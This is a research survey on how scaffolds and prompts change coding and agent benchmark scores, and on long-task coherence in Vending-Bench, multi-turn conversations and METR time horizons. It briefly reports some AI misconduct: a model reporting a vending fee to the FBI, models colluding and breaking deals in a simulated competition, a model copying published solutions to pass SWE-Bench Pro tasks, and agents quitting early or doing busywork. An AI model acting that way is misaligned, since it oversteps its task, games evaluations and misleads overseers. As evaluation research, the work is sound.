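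On 447 other tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent over four models was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Some individual pairings differed much more. For example, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in Claude Code or mini-SWE-agent. When a response reaches the length limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended at that limit, and 33 of them failed.

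OpenCode also had the largest advantage in the study. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the larger set of tasks, the two scaffolds' scores were less than 2 points apart.

Costs varied more than scores. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. One reason is that Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent. For Claude Opus 5.5, costs on the hard tasks differed by only 8%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks and found that they differed by up to 40 times in tokens per solved task, but by no more than 8 percentage points in success rate.

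### The smallest difference a test can detect

A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. Suppose a tester runs the same $n$ tasks once in each of two scaffolds, and the outcomes differ on a share $d$ of the tasks. If neither scaffold is better, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, and the difference in scores has a standard error of about $\sqrt{d/n}$. To detect a real difference 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, that difference must be about 2.8 standard errors:

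$$\Delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

The table uses Liu and Han's figure of 13% for $d$.

| Tasks | Expected disagreements | Range of differences from noise alone (95%) | Smallest difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | ±7.9 points | 11.3 points |
| 500 | 65 | ±3.2 points | 4.5 points |
| 2,500 | 325 | ±1.4 points | 2.0 points |

Using the same tasks for both scaffolds makes much smaller differences detectable. With two separate sets of 80 tasks and scores near 50%, the smallest detectable difference would be about 22 points. Repeated runs also help, and four runs of each scaffold halve the figures in the last column if the disagreements are mostly random.

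The formula is slightly optimistic for small sets. Liu and Han's exact calculation gives 5.2 points for 447 tasks. With 45 tasks and typical rates of disagreement, they found that a test could not reach 80% power, however large the difference.

Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, compared each developer's scaffold with a neutral one called deepagents, running 80 private tasks twice per scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of tasks in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in the neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in the neutral one. The 95% interval for the developer's advantage runs from −10.0 to +7.5 points for Opus and from −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT-5.5, so the results don't rule out an average gain of five points from the developer's scaffold for either model.

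The average for Opus may also combine two opposite effects. Anthropic's scaffold scored 9.0 points lower on 61 tasks from software repositories and 23.7 points higher on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and the 23.7-point gain amounts to between four and five problems, so the pattern needs a new test. GPT-5.5 solved every contest problem with both scaffolds.

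Small tests can also produce large gaps by chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a 27-point gap between scaffolds on a customer-service benchmark, but that is four tasks out of 15, and single runs varied by about 13 points from noise. *Terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* found that 24 of 25 gaps between neighboring entries on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a larger command-line benchmark, did not exceed noise.

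A single run can give a misleading comparison of scaffolds even with several hundred tasks. In one of Liu and Han's runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 447-task set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the next run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode. This difference was statistically significant in that run alone, but not when Liu and Han combined the two runs.

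### Context, plans and tools

Comparing whole scaffolds does not show which parts matter. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one scaffold and varied three of its parts, testing 176 settings in total across four models and two benchmarks.

The first part manages the *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once. During a long run, the record of commands and their output can outgrow the window. The scaffold can prevent this by deleting old tool output, summarizing old steps, or both. These methods raised the average score on SWE-Bench Verified by 35.7 points with a window of 32,000 tokens, but by only 2.7 points with a window of 128,000.

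The gain shrank because fewer runs overflowed the larger window. Without any context management, 8.7% of runs overflowed it, compared with 78.7% for the smaller window. A third method stored deleted output so that the model could retrieve it later, but the models rarely did so, and the method did not raise scores. Runs in this study lasted at most 300 steps. Much longer work, such as some optimization tasks, could still fill a large window.

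Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, also found a large gain with a small context window of 20,480 tokens. A scaffold that shortened old tool output and responded when work stalled solved 72 of 169 tasks, compared with 43 for a version that kept the whole conversation. In both studies, much of the elicitation gap came from a limit that the testers had set.

Fan and colleagues then tested the other two parts with the larger window. One was a written plan that the model updates as it works. The other was a set of tools for reading, searching and editing files, which they replaced with a bare command line. These are the scores on SWE-Bench Verified:

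| Model | Plan and full tools | No plan | Command line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3, 30 billion parameters | 25.2% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Nemotron-3, 120 billion | 44.0% | 46.6% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron-3, 550 billion | 65.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, 128 billion | 68.6% | 69.0% | 45.4% |

The plan nearly doubled the smallest model's score, mainly by keeping it from stopping early. The share of its runs that ended before it had edited any file fell from 68.6% without a plan to 27.8% with one. For the two highest-scoring models, the plan made little difference to the score but cut costs by about 30%, because they took fewer steps to recheck finished work.

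The effect of the tools depended on the model and the task. With only a command line, the smallest model often kept calling tools that had been removed, which ended 66% of its runs on Terminal-Bench. Without the tools, Mistral scored 23 points lower on SWE-Bench Verified but nearly 7 points higher on Terminal-Bench, where most of the work is done in a command line anyway.

*Beyond the Model* (2026), a component study of ten Qwen and DeepSeek models, credits the gains from good scaffolds mainly to structured tool use and better-regulated exploration.

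### Parts that interfere with each other

Designers often assume that each part they add to a scaffold helps or at least does no harm. Liu (2026) tested this assumption in *More Is Not Always Better* by comparing all 32 combinations of five parts: tools, planning instructions, a memory, a format for written reasoning, and a prompt to reflect after each step. The main model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

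On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different articles, tools alone scored 0.233 and all five parts together scored 0.177. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. On school mathematics, the best combination (tools, written reasoning and reflection) solved 43% of problems, compared with 24% for all five parts.

Liu stresses that some smaller combination matched or beat the full set in every setting. Chance alone would usually produce that result, because if all 32 combinations were equally good, the best of the other 31 would score higher than the full set about 97% of the time. The HotpotQA result is stronger, because Liu repeated that comparison in ten runs and tools alone did better in eight.

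The interference weakened in larger models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.441 with its best combination and 0.372 with all five parts, but this was a single run and the difference was not significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 0.395 and 0.398 with every combination tested, so the extra parts did no harm but added almost nothing to tools alone.

On average, adding planning lowered the small Llama model's score but helped Fan and colleagues' smallest model. The tasks may explain the difference. Liu's agents had at most four steps and could write only 256 tokens in each, so an instruction to break the question into parts used up scarce space. Fan and colleagues' agents had up to 300 steps, and the plan kept them from stopping early.

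Dividing work among several agents has similarly mixed effects. On the Tower of Hanoi, where each move depends on the position left by the last one, two copies of Gemini taking turns did worse than one. In METR's preliminary measurements, Triframe's use of many copies of the model helped GPT-5, but Opus 4.5 did better with the simple loop.

### Gaps of up to 28 points on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* found much larger differences. It compared ReAct with two more structured scaffolds. The first divides the work among a planner, an actor that uses tools, and a rater that reviews progress. In the second, the model writes a plan without tools, and a fresh session carries it out. Five models made three attempts at each of 53 easier and 86 harder questions.

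On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 points excluding runs interrupted by a software fault, and by 14 points counting those runs as failures. Most of the interrupted runs were in the two structured scaffolds. Neither figure is clearly right. An interrupted run is weak evidence about the scaffold, but excluding such runs may favor the structured scaffolds if the fault was more common on difficult questions. On the easier questions, excluding them reduces Opus's gap from 13 points to 3.

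GPT-5.5's gaps were 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. If attempts at GAIA questions disagree as often as Liu and Han's reruns did, three identical scaffolds would show a gap of about 3 points on average from noise alone. GPT-5.5's gaps are not much larger than that, but even the lower figure for Opus on the harder questions is well above it.

The study switched reasoning off for every model, mainly to control costs. The two structured scaffolds had a web search tool, while ReAct had a browser that the model had to operate itself, so part of the 28 points may come from better access to information rather than from planning or review.

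### Evidence from leaderboards

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of agent scores and costs, usually runs each model in both a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for the benchmark. In a 2026 forum post, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed its results for 18 models. The benchmark and the cost of the run together explained about 52% of the variation in accuracy. Adding the identity of the scaffold as a predictor improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model. In some cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost.

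This does not mean that the choice of scaffold affects accuracy more than the choice of model. Holding cost constant removes part of the difference between models, because better models usually cost more to run. Most of the comparisons also involve the same general-purpose scaffold, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a different baseline could have changed many of their results. Replacing that scaffold improved some models' performance on GAIA and worsened others'.

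A scaffold can raise every model's score without changing their order. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agreed on the ranking of the same models. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. The Online Mind2Web figure is very uncertain, with an interval from almost 0 to 0.58. High agreement does not indicate how large the elicitation gap is, since a poor scaffold could lower all the scores equally.

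A model can also get the same score with two scaffolds while solving different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on CORE-Bench with each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of 39 tasks. Rerunning each scaffold would show how much of that difference was due to chance.

The SWE-bench leaderboard, to which teams submit their own results, has even wider ranges. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a median range of 15.6 points among models entered with more than one scaffold. The widest range was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, which solved between 168 and 317 of 500 tasks across nine scaffolds. Noise cannot explain a difference that large, but the teams may also have differed in skill and in how long they spent adapting a scaffold to the model. The result may not apply to current models.

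### Swings on SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-Bench Verified, and flaws in its original version could produce large score differences between scaffolds. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks. They report that one frontier model with internet access copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those 351. The difference of 114 tasks is about 16 percentage points on the full benchmark, so a scaffold with web access could gain that much without making the model any better at programming.

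Dan and colleagues then tested three open-weight models on the revised benchmark. They blocked internet access and ran each model in the scaffolds mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi.

| Model | Range on all 642 tasks | Tasks solved out of the 51 hardest |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% to 96.6% | 43 to 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 96.0% to 97.7% | 41 to 45 |
| Inkling | 84.1% to 91.6% | 21 to 32 |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored too close to the maximum on the full benchmark for it to show much difference between scaffolds. Their scores on the hardest tasks had more room to vary but were still similar across scaffolds. Inkling's scores on the hardest tasks, by contrast, varied by 22 points. Its lowest scores all came from Pi, and the other two scaffolds were within 2 points of each other on the full benchmark. These results do not support a general claim that open-weight models are highly sensitive to the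 scaffold, but a tester who used only Pi would have underestimated Inkling.

### Weak baselines and missing tools

The best and worst scaffolds can score differently because the best is unusually good or because the worst is unusually bad. If the tester already has a competent scaffold, another scaffold's poor performance is not evidence about the elicitation gap.

Many of the large gaps involve a scaffold with an obvious handicap. Fan and colleagues found their largest gains when they compared context management with none. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. By contrast, METR, Liu and Han, and Arjmandi compared scaffolds that already worked well and mostly found small differences. DeepSeek's 14-point gain in OpenCode does not fit this pattern, since mini-SWE-agent worked well with DeepSeek on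 the larger set of tasks.

Tools account for some of the largest effects. In Liu's HotpotQA experiment, combinations with tools averaged 0.204 and those without averaged 0.043.

But the missing search tool cannot fully explain the GAIA results. GPT-5.5 had the same difference in tools as Opus 4.7, yet its gap was only 6 points. It may have answered more questions from its training data or used the browser more effectively.

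### Model strength

Stronger models may depend less on their scaffold. Fan and colleagues' planning results support this, as does the disappearance of Liu's interference effect in Claude Haiku 4.5. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) examines 13 models that the finance-software company Ramp had tested in both their developers' scaffolds and a generic one. Models with higher scores on a general intelligence index tended to lose fewer points in the generic scaffold. Claude Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 points, and Opus 5.5 gained 3.4.

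The relationship was weak. Model strength explained about 30% of the variation, and the result just missed statistical significance. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder had almost the same index score, but Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8.

Part of the pattern may be a ceiling effect, since Opus 5.5 scored 93% to 95% on the larger set of tasks in Liu and Han's experiment. The hard tasks are more informative because Opus 5.5 left at least seven of the 45 unsolved each time. It solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

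On the harder GAIA questions, Opus 4.7 gained more from structure than the smaller Claude models did, once interrupted runs were excluded. This is the main evidence that stronger models do not always need less from a scaffold. Opus 4.7 may have gained more partly because reasoning was switched off, since a scaffold that makes the model plan and review its work could supply some of what it would otherwise do in its chain of thought.

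A test by Liu and Han fits this idea. When they switched off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on the hard tasks fell by 11 points in the bare mini-SWE-agent scaffold but rose by 2 to 3 points in Claude Code and OpenCode. With only 45 tasks, these changes could be due to chance. Repeating the GAIA comparison with reasoning on would be a better test.

### Training on a particular scaffold

A model may also do best in the scaffold it trained with. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested four open models fine-tuned on records of agents at work, and their two base models. The table shows SWE-Bench Verified scores for both base models and two of the fine-tuned models, which had trained on runs in the OpenHands scaffold.

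| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before fine-tuning | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego, fine-tuned from it | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, before fine-tuning | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius, fine-tuned from it | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

SWE-Lego's score dropped 44 points in OpenCode largely because OpenCode could not parse the format of the model's tool calls. The 29-point drop for Nebius's model in mini-SWE-agent is better evidence that the model had learned behavior specific to OpenHands.

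Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning caused the differences, because the base models' scores varied by fewer points. But the base models also scored lower, so they had fewer points to lose. Qwen3-32B scored 72% lower in its worst scaffold than in its best, a larger proportional drop than Nebius had. Fine-tuning also raised scores in most of the scaffolds that the models had not trained with. In mini-SWE-agent, for example, SWE-Lego scored 37.6% and its base model scored 8.0%.

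Frontier models depend less on their developers' own scaffolds. Neither Arjmandi nor METR found a clear average advantage for those scaffolds. In Liu and Han's test, Opus 5.5 did about 2 points better in Claude Code than in the other scaffolds on the larger set of tasks, but no better on the hard ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own scaffold, which was within the range of its results in the other three. However, testers of a narrowly fine-tuned open model should include the scaffold it was trained with, because a low score in other scaffolds may reflect unfamiliar tool formats more than limited capability.

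## Observations of agents on very long tasks

The agents in most scaffold comparisons worked for at most a few hundred steps. Longer work also requires *long-horizon coherence*, which means keeping to a goal and a correct picture of the situation over hundreds or thousands of steps. An agent can perform each step well and still lack this coherence, for example if it loses track of an order it placed last week. A scaffold could help by storing notes, trimming the history or restarting a stalled run. There is little evidence on whether this works, because each run is expensive and testers can usually afford only a few.

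### A simulated vending business

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the cash. It instructs a second agent to do physical jobs, such as filling the machine. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards, so early mistakes carry over.

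The scaffold was a basic agent loop that showed the model the last 30,000 tokens of its history and gave it three places to store notes, with no set size limit. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took 5 to 10 hours. The score was net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price.

| | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold | Fewest units sold |
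|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 473 | 65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

Sonnet averaged more than twice the person's result but made money in only three of its five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash's average came from one good run, and its other four runs failed within a few days without a sale.

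The breakdowns usually began when a wholesaler's email gave an expected delivery date and the agent tried to fill the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. The second agent then reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have fixed this, but the models treated it as a crisis. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. In another, o3-mini started writing its tool calls as ordinary text and made no working call for about 1,300 messages. Few runs recovered, though Gemini 2.0 Flash resumed sales after going back to an old email about the delivery.

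These observations do not show that the elicitation gap was small. Many of the failures had the same trigger, so one line in the prompt about delivery times might have prevented them, but Backlund and Petersson did not report testing this.

### Memory and the full context window

Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini a memory of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of recent history, and the agents with more memory did worse. Results varied too much between runs for five runs per setting to establish that more memory hurts, but there was no sign that it helped. The models also made little use of stored notes. Sonnet wrote a long summary to its scratchpad every day but never read one back. Fan and colleagues similarly found that the coding agents they tested rarely retrieved stored output.

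The agents' breakdowns did not closely track the point when their memory filled up and the oldest messages began to drop out. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after that point. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. Backlund and Petersson concluded that a growing input could not be the only cause of the decline.

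The correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling after 25 days although its memory took 111 days to fill. Without it, the correlation across the other eight models is about 0.81. Even that would not show that full memory causes breakdowns, because a model that uses fewer messages per simulated day will tend both to fill its memory and to stop selling later. Sonnet's 51 extra days are better evidence, because they show that agents can work well with a full memory, though losing old messages may still do gradual damage.

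### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs, Backlund and Petersson's company, has since released a harder version. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the simulation now lasts a year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. AI Engineer (2026), a conference site, describes a slide on which Andon Labs listed the new version at about 2,000 turns per run and the other agent benchmarks at 175 or fewer.

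In spring 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led the company's ranking with an average of about $7,200, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the results. GPT-5.4 came second with about $6,100. The next three models, GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, finished between $5,400 and $6,000.

In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. In that test, three models ran competing machines and emailed each other, so the figure is not comparable with the spring averages.

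The new version also changed the scaffold, which now shows the model up to 69,000 tokens of history and includes new tools for notes and reminders. The simulation and scoring changed at the same time, so comparing old and new scores cannot isolate the scaffold's effect. That would require running the same model with and without the new tools. Differences among the spring averages come from the models, since they all apparently had the same tools, prompt and memory limit.

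Coherence may no longer limit the best models. They kept using their tools steadily all year, whereas tool use in the first version declined over time. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, or $206 a day for 302 days, so Sonnet 4.6 reached about 11% of that. Much of the gap probably comes from weaker business decisions, such as which products to stock and how hard to negotiate.

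### Execution with the plan supplied

Running a vending business requires planning, knowledge and care, so you can't tell from a failed run which was missing. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave the model the plan and all the facts it needed, so it only had to carry out the steps. They provided a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

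Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per step, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models went longer without a mistake than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

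Accuracy also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, so an error in that total did not by itself make the answer wrong.

Accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1 even when the history contained no errors, which shows the effect of a longer input. It was lower still when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop *self-conditioning* and suggest that it happens because language models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more.

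Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history contained no errors, so scale largely solved the problem of length. Their accuracy still fell as the share of errors grew. Asking for a chain of thought did not prevent the decline from earlier errors. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, had stable accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

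Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B failed within 15 turns, because the history contains no errors until the model makes one. It matters more in tasks that allow a few mistakes, where it makes recovery harder. Sinha and colleagues looked for similar patterns in records of failed agent runs and estimated that these occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% on a household-task benchmark. They acknowledge that such judgments are subjective.

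They also tried three remedies that need no training:

- A prompt to recheck the previous total helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text filled the context window and accuracy then collapsed sooner. It did almost nothing for the Qwen3 thinking models, which often made mistakes in the recheck itself.
- A majority vote, using as many tokens as a chain of thought would, gave Gemma 3 12B only a marginal gain.
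- Showing the model only its most recent turns improved performance considerably, and shorter windows worked better.

The last remedy works because the latest total contains everything the model needs. MAKER, the Tower of Hanoi scaffold, relied on the same property. An agent running a business cannot discard its history so freely, because it may need to refer to an order from three weeks ago.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not complete more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These are 2025 models, but almost any of them would have scored close to 100% on a single addition, which shows how poorly a short test predicts performance on a long one.

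### Information spread over several turns

A conversation can go wrong long before turn 100. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions for tasks such as programming, database queries and school mathematics, and split each into pieces. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. In the split version, the simulated user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready, then reveals at most one further fact per turn.

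All 15 models did worse on every task when the information arrived in pieces, with an average loss of 39%. This happened even though the split version gave them extra chances, since they could attempt an answer on each turn and one correct attempt counted as a success. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept 64% and 61% of their original performance, about the same as GPT-4.1 at 62%.

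Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times, which let them separate ability from reliability. They defined *aptitude* as a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, and *unreliability* as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could usually still solve the problem, but did so much less often. They tended to guess at missing details, propose a full answer too early and stick to it.

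Two simple scaffolds repeated the user's information. These are average scores on four of the tasks:

| Condition | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a full list at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

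Repeating earlier pieces of the instructions on every turn recovered 18% of GPT-4o's performance loss, and listing them at the end recovered about half. Laban and colleagues conclude that a scaffold is probably not enough and that developers should train models to handle multi-turn conversations.

In their table, GPT-4o scored 76.6 when the full list came at the end of an old conversation and 90.9 when the same list came at the start of a new one, so most of the remaining loss came from the earlier conversation. A scaffold that collected the user's facts and then opened a new conversation could recover nearly all of the loss, provided it could tell when the user had finished. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, likewise argue that the cause is a misunderstanding between user and model rather than a lack of capability, and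 report that their method reduced the loss significantly in a range of models.

### Doubling the score on an optimization task

An experiment from June 2026 gives the best reason to doubt that prompts and scaffolds add little on long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produce poems that matched a hidden judge's preferences. The agent could submit poems to the judge and see their scores, called labels, up to a fixed limit. It then handed in its best prompt, which the experimenters scored on new poems. They used five judges with different preferences.

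A better prompt and a scaffold that restarted the agent roughly doubled the score at every budget. The most effective part of the prompt was a short note that the task was learnable and near-perfect scores were possible. With a budget of 1,000 labels, this note raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412.

The experimenters also tried four scaffolds on Opus 4.6, in combination with the better prompt and a budget of 10,000 labels:

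| Scaffold | What happened |
|---|---|
| Answers every submission with an instruction to work harder | 13 of 15 agents declared that they had run out of ideas, and the runs left more than half the budget unused on average |
| Withholds the final evaluation until the agent has used 95% of the budget | Agents used nearly all their labels, but spent many of them rescoring old prompts in large batches |
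| Replaces the agent at each submission with a fresh one, which gets its files and a summary | Among the two highest scores |
| Shortens the history every 40,000 tokens | Among the two highest scores |

The two successful scaffolds reduce the amount of old text in the model's context. This fits the gains that Sinha and colleagues got from a shorter history and the advantage of a new conversation in the multi-turn experiment. A long system prompt urging the model to really try did not help, nor did a more elaborate scaffold in which a manager agent divided the budget among other agents.

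These results come from one kind of task, and the note about learnability gave the agent information that the experimenters had but a real user might not. On an open research problem, for example, nobody can honestly promise that a near-perfect answer exists. Still, the gain was large, and a tester who had tried only the "work harder" loop would have concluded that Opus 4.6 was close to its limit.

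### Lack of skill and stopping early

A low score on a long task can mean that the agent works badly or that it stops working. If an agent gains $g$ points per label on average and uses $n$ labels, its score is roughly

$$S \approx S_0 + g\,n,$$

where $S_0$ is the score it starts from. An agent with a budget of 10,000 labels that stops after 3,000 could do better by raising either $g$ or $n$. The note about learnability raised $g$, since agents used no more labels than before but wrote about 1.3 times as many tokens thinking about them. Withholding the evaluation raised $n$, but $g$ fell because the extra labels went to prompts the agent had already tested.

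An agent's statement that it has no ideas left is poor evidence that it lacks skill. A better test is to replace the agent with a fresh copy that starts from the same files. If the copy keeps improving the score, the first agent stopped too early. If several copies stall at the same score, a lack of skill is more likely. METR thought that telling Claude Code and Codex not to give up might help them. That is a weaker test because the agent may respond with busywork.

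When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee from Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and often just waited for the next day. It had ordered and sold goods in other runs, so it had the skill but did not keep using it. The leading models on Vending-Bench 2 stayed active throughout the simulated year but still earned far less than a good strategy would, which points instead to a lack of skill.

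### Time horizons in late 2026

Agents can now complete much longer tasks than these early results suggest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which suggests that its tasks were becoming too short to measure the best models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added tasks that take people far longer (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026) and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. In the original measurements, the length of task that the leading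 models could complete had doubled every four months.

A time horizon is measured in human working time, so it does not directly measure how long an agent can keep going. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. Vending-Bench took models up to 2,000 messages, but the human baseline participant spent only five hours on it. A model could therefore have a long time horizon and still lose track of a simple business, or the reverse.

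Success also varies between tasks of similar length. METR runs each task six times, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. More sampling would probably help most on the tasks with mixed results.

METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for each model before the main test, so its figures already include some elicitation. It found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own scaffolds, which suggests that better models account for most of the growth. The set of tasks has also changed. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) were 8 hours or longer, so its estimates for the strongest models were imprecise.

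The gains are clearest on work that a program can check. Newsroom America also describes two of METR's tests that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. On such tasks, a scaffold has no reliable way to catch mistakes.

### Conclusions from a handful of runs

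Five runs can show that success and collapse are both possible, but they give a very imprecise estimate of how often either happens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made money in three of five runs, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. Even five successes out of five would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. So o3-mini's four successes do not show that it was more reliable than Sonnet.

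Comparing scaffolds requires many more runs. If a new scaffold raised the share of profitable runs from 60% to 90%, a very large improvement, a tester would need about 32 runs with each scaffold to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At 25 million tokens per run, that is 1.6 billion tokens for one model. By contrast, Laban and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 short conversations for about $5,000.

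The records of long runs are often more informative than the scores because they show what the agent did just before a breakdown. A table of balances, for example, would not have revealed that agents in Vending-Bench misread delivery dates. But a plausible explanation of one run can be wrong, and confirming it takes a second set of runs in which only the suspected cause changes. Sinha and colleagues could do this easily by editing the history in a simple addition task, but nobody appears to have done it for a year-long business simulation.

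## Predicting where elicitation gaps are small

Suppose a tester tries several serious methods on a task and none of them raises the score. It is tempting to infer that the score is already close to the best the model can do. If so, evaluators could spend less effort on such tasks and accept narrower safety margins. The inference needs four premises:

1. The test could have shown a gain. The score had room to rise, there were enough tasks to detect a rise, and the grading was correct.
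2. The tester applied each method competently, without bugs and with a large enough budget.
3. The methods differed in kind, so the failure of one did not make the failure of the others almost certain.
4. Methods that nobody tried would have done no better.

The early Blocksworld tests of GPT-4 went wrong because they tried methods that were too similar. A prompt that demonstrated search later raised the score by 47 points. Testers can't directly check how untried methods would have done, so they have to work out why the score stayed flat.

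### Four causes of a null result

| Cause | Checks | Likely elicitation gap |
|---|---|---|
| The task is beyond the model (floor) | Many samples per task, partial credit, shorter versions of the task | Small for now, but a stronger model may benefit from the same method |
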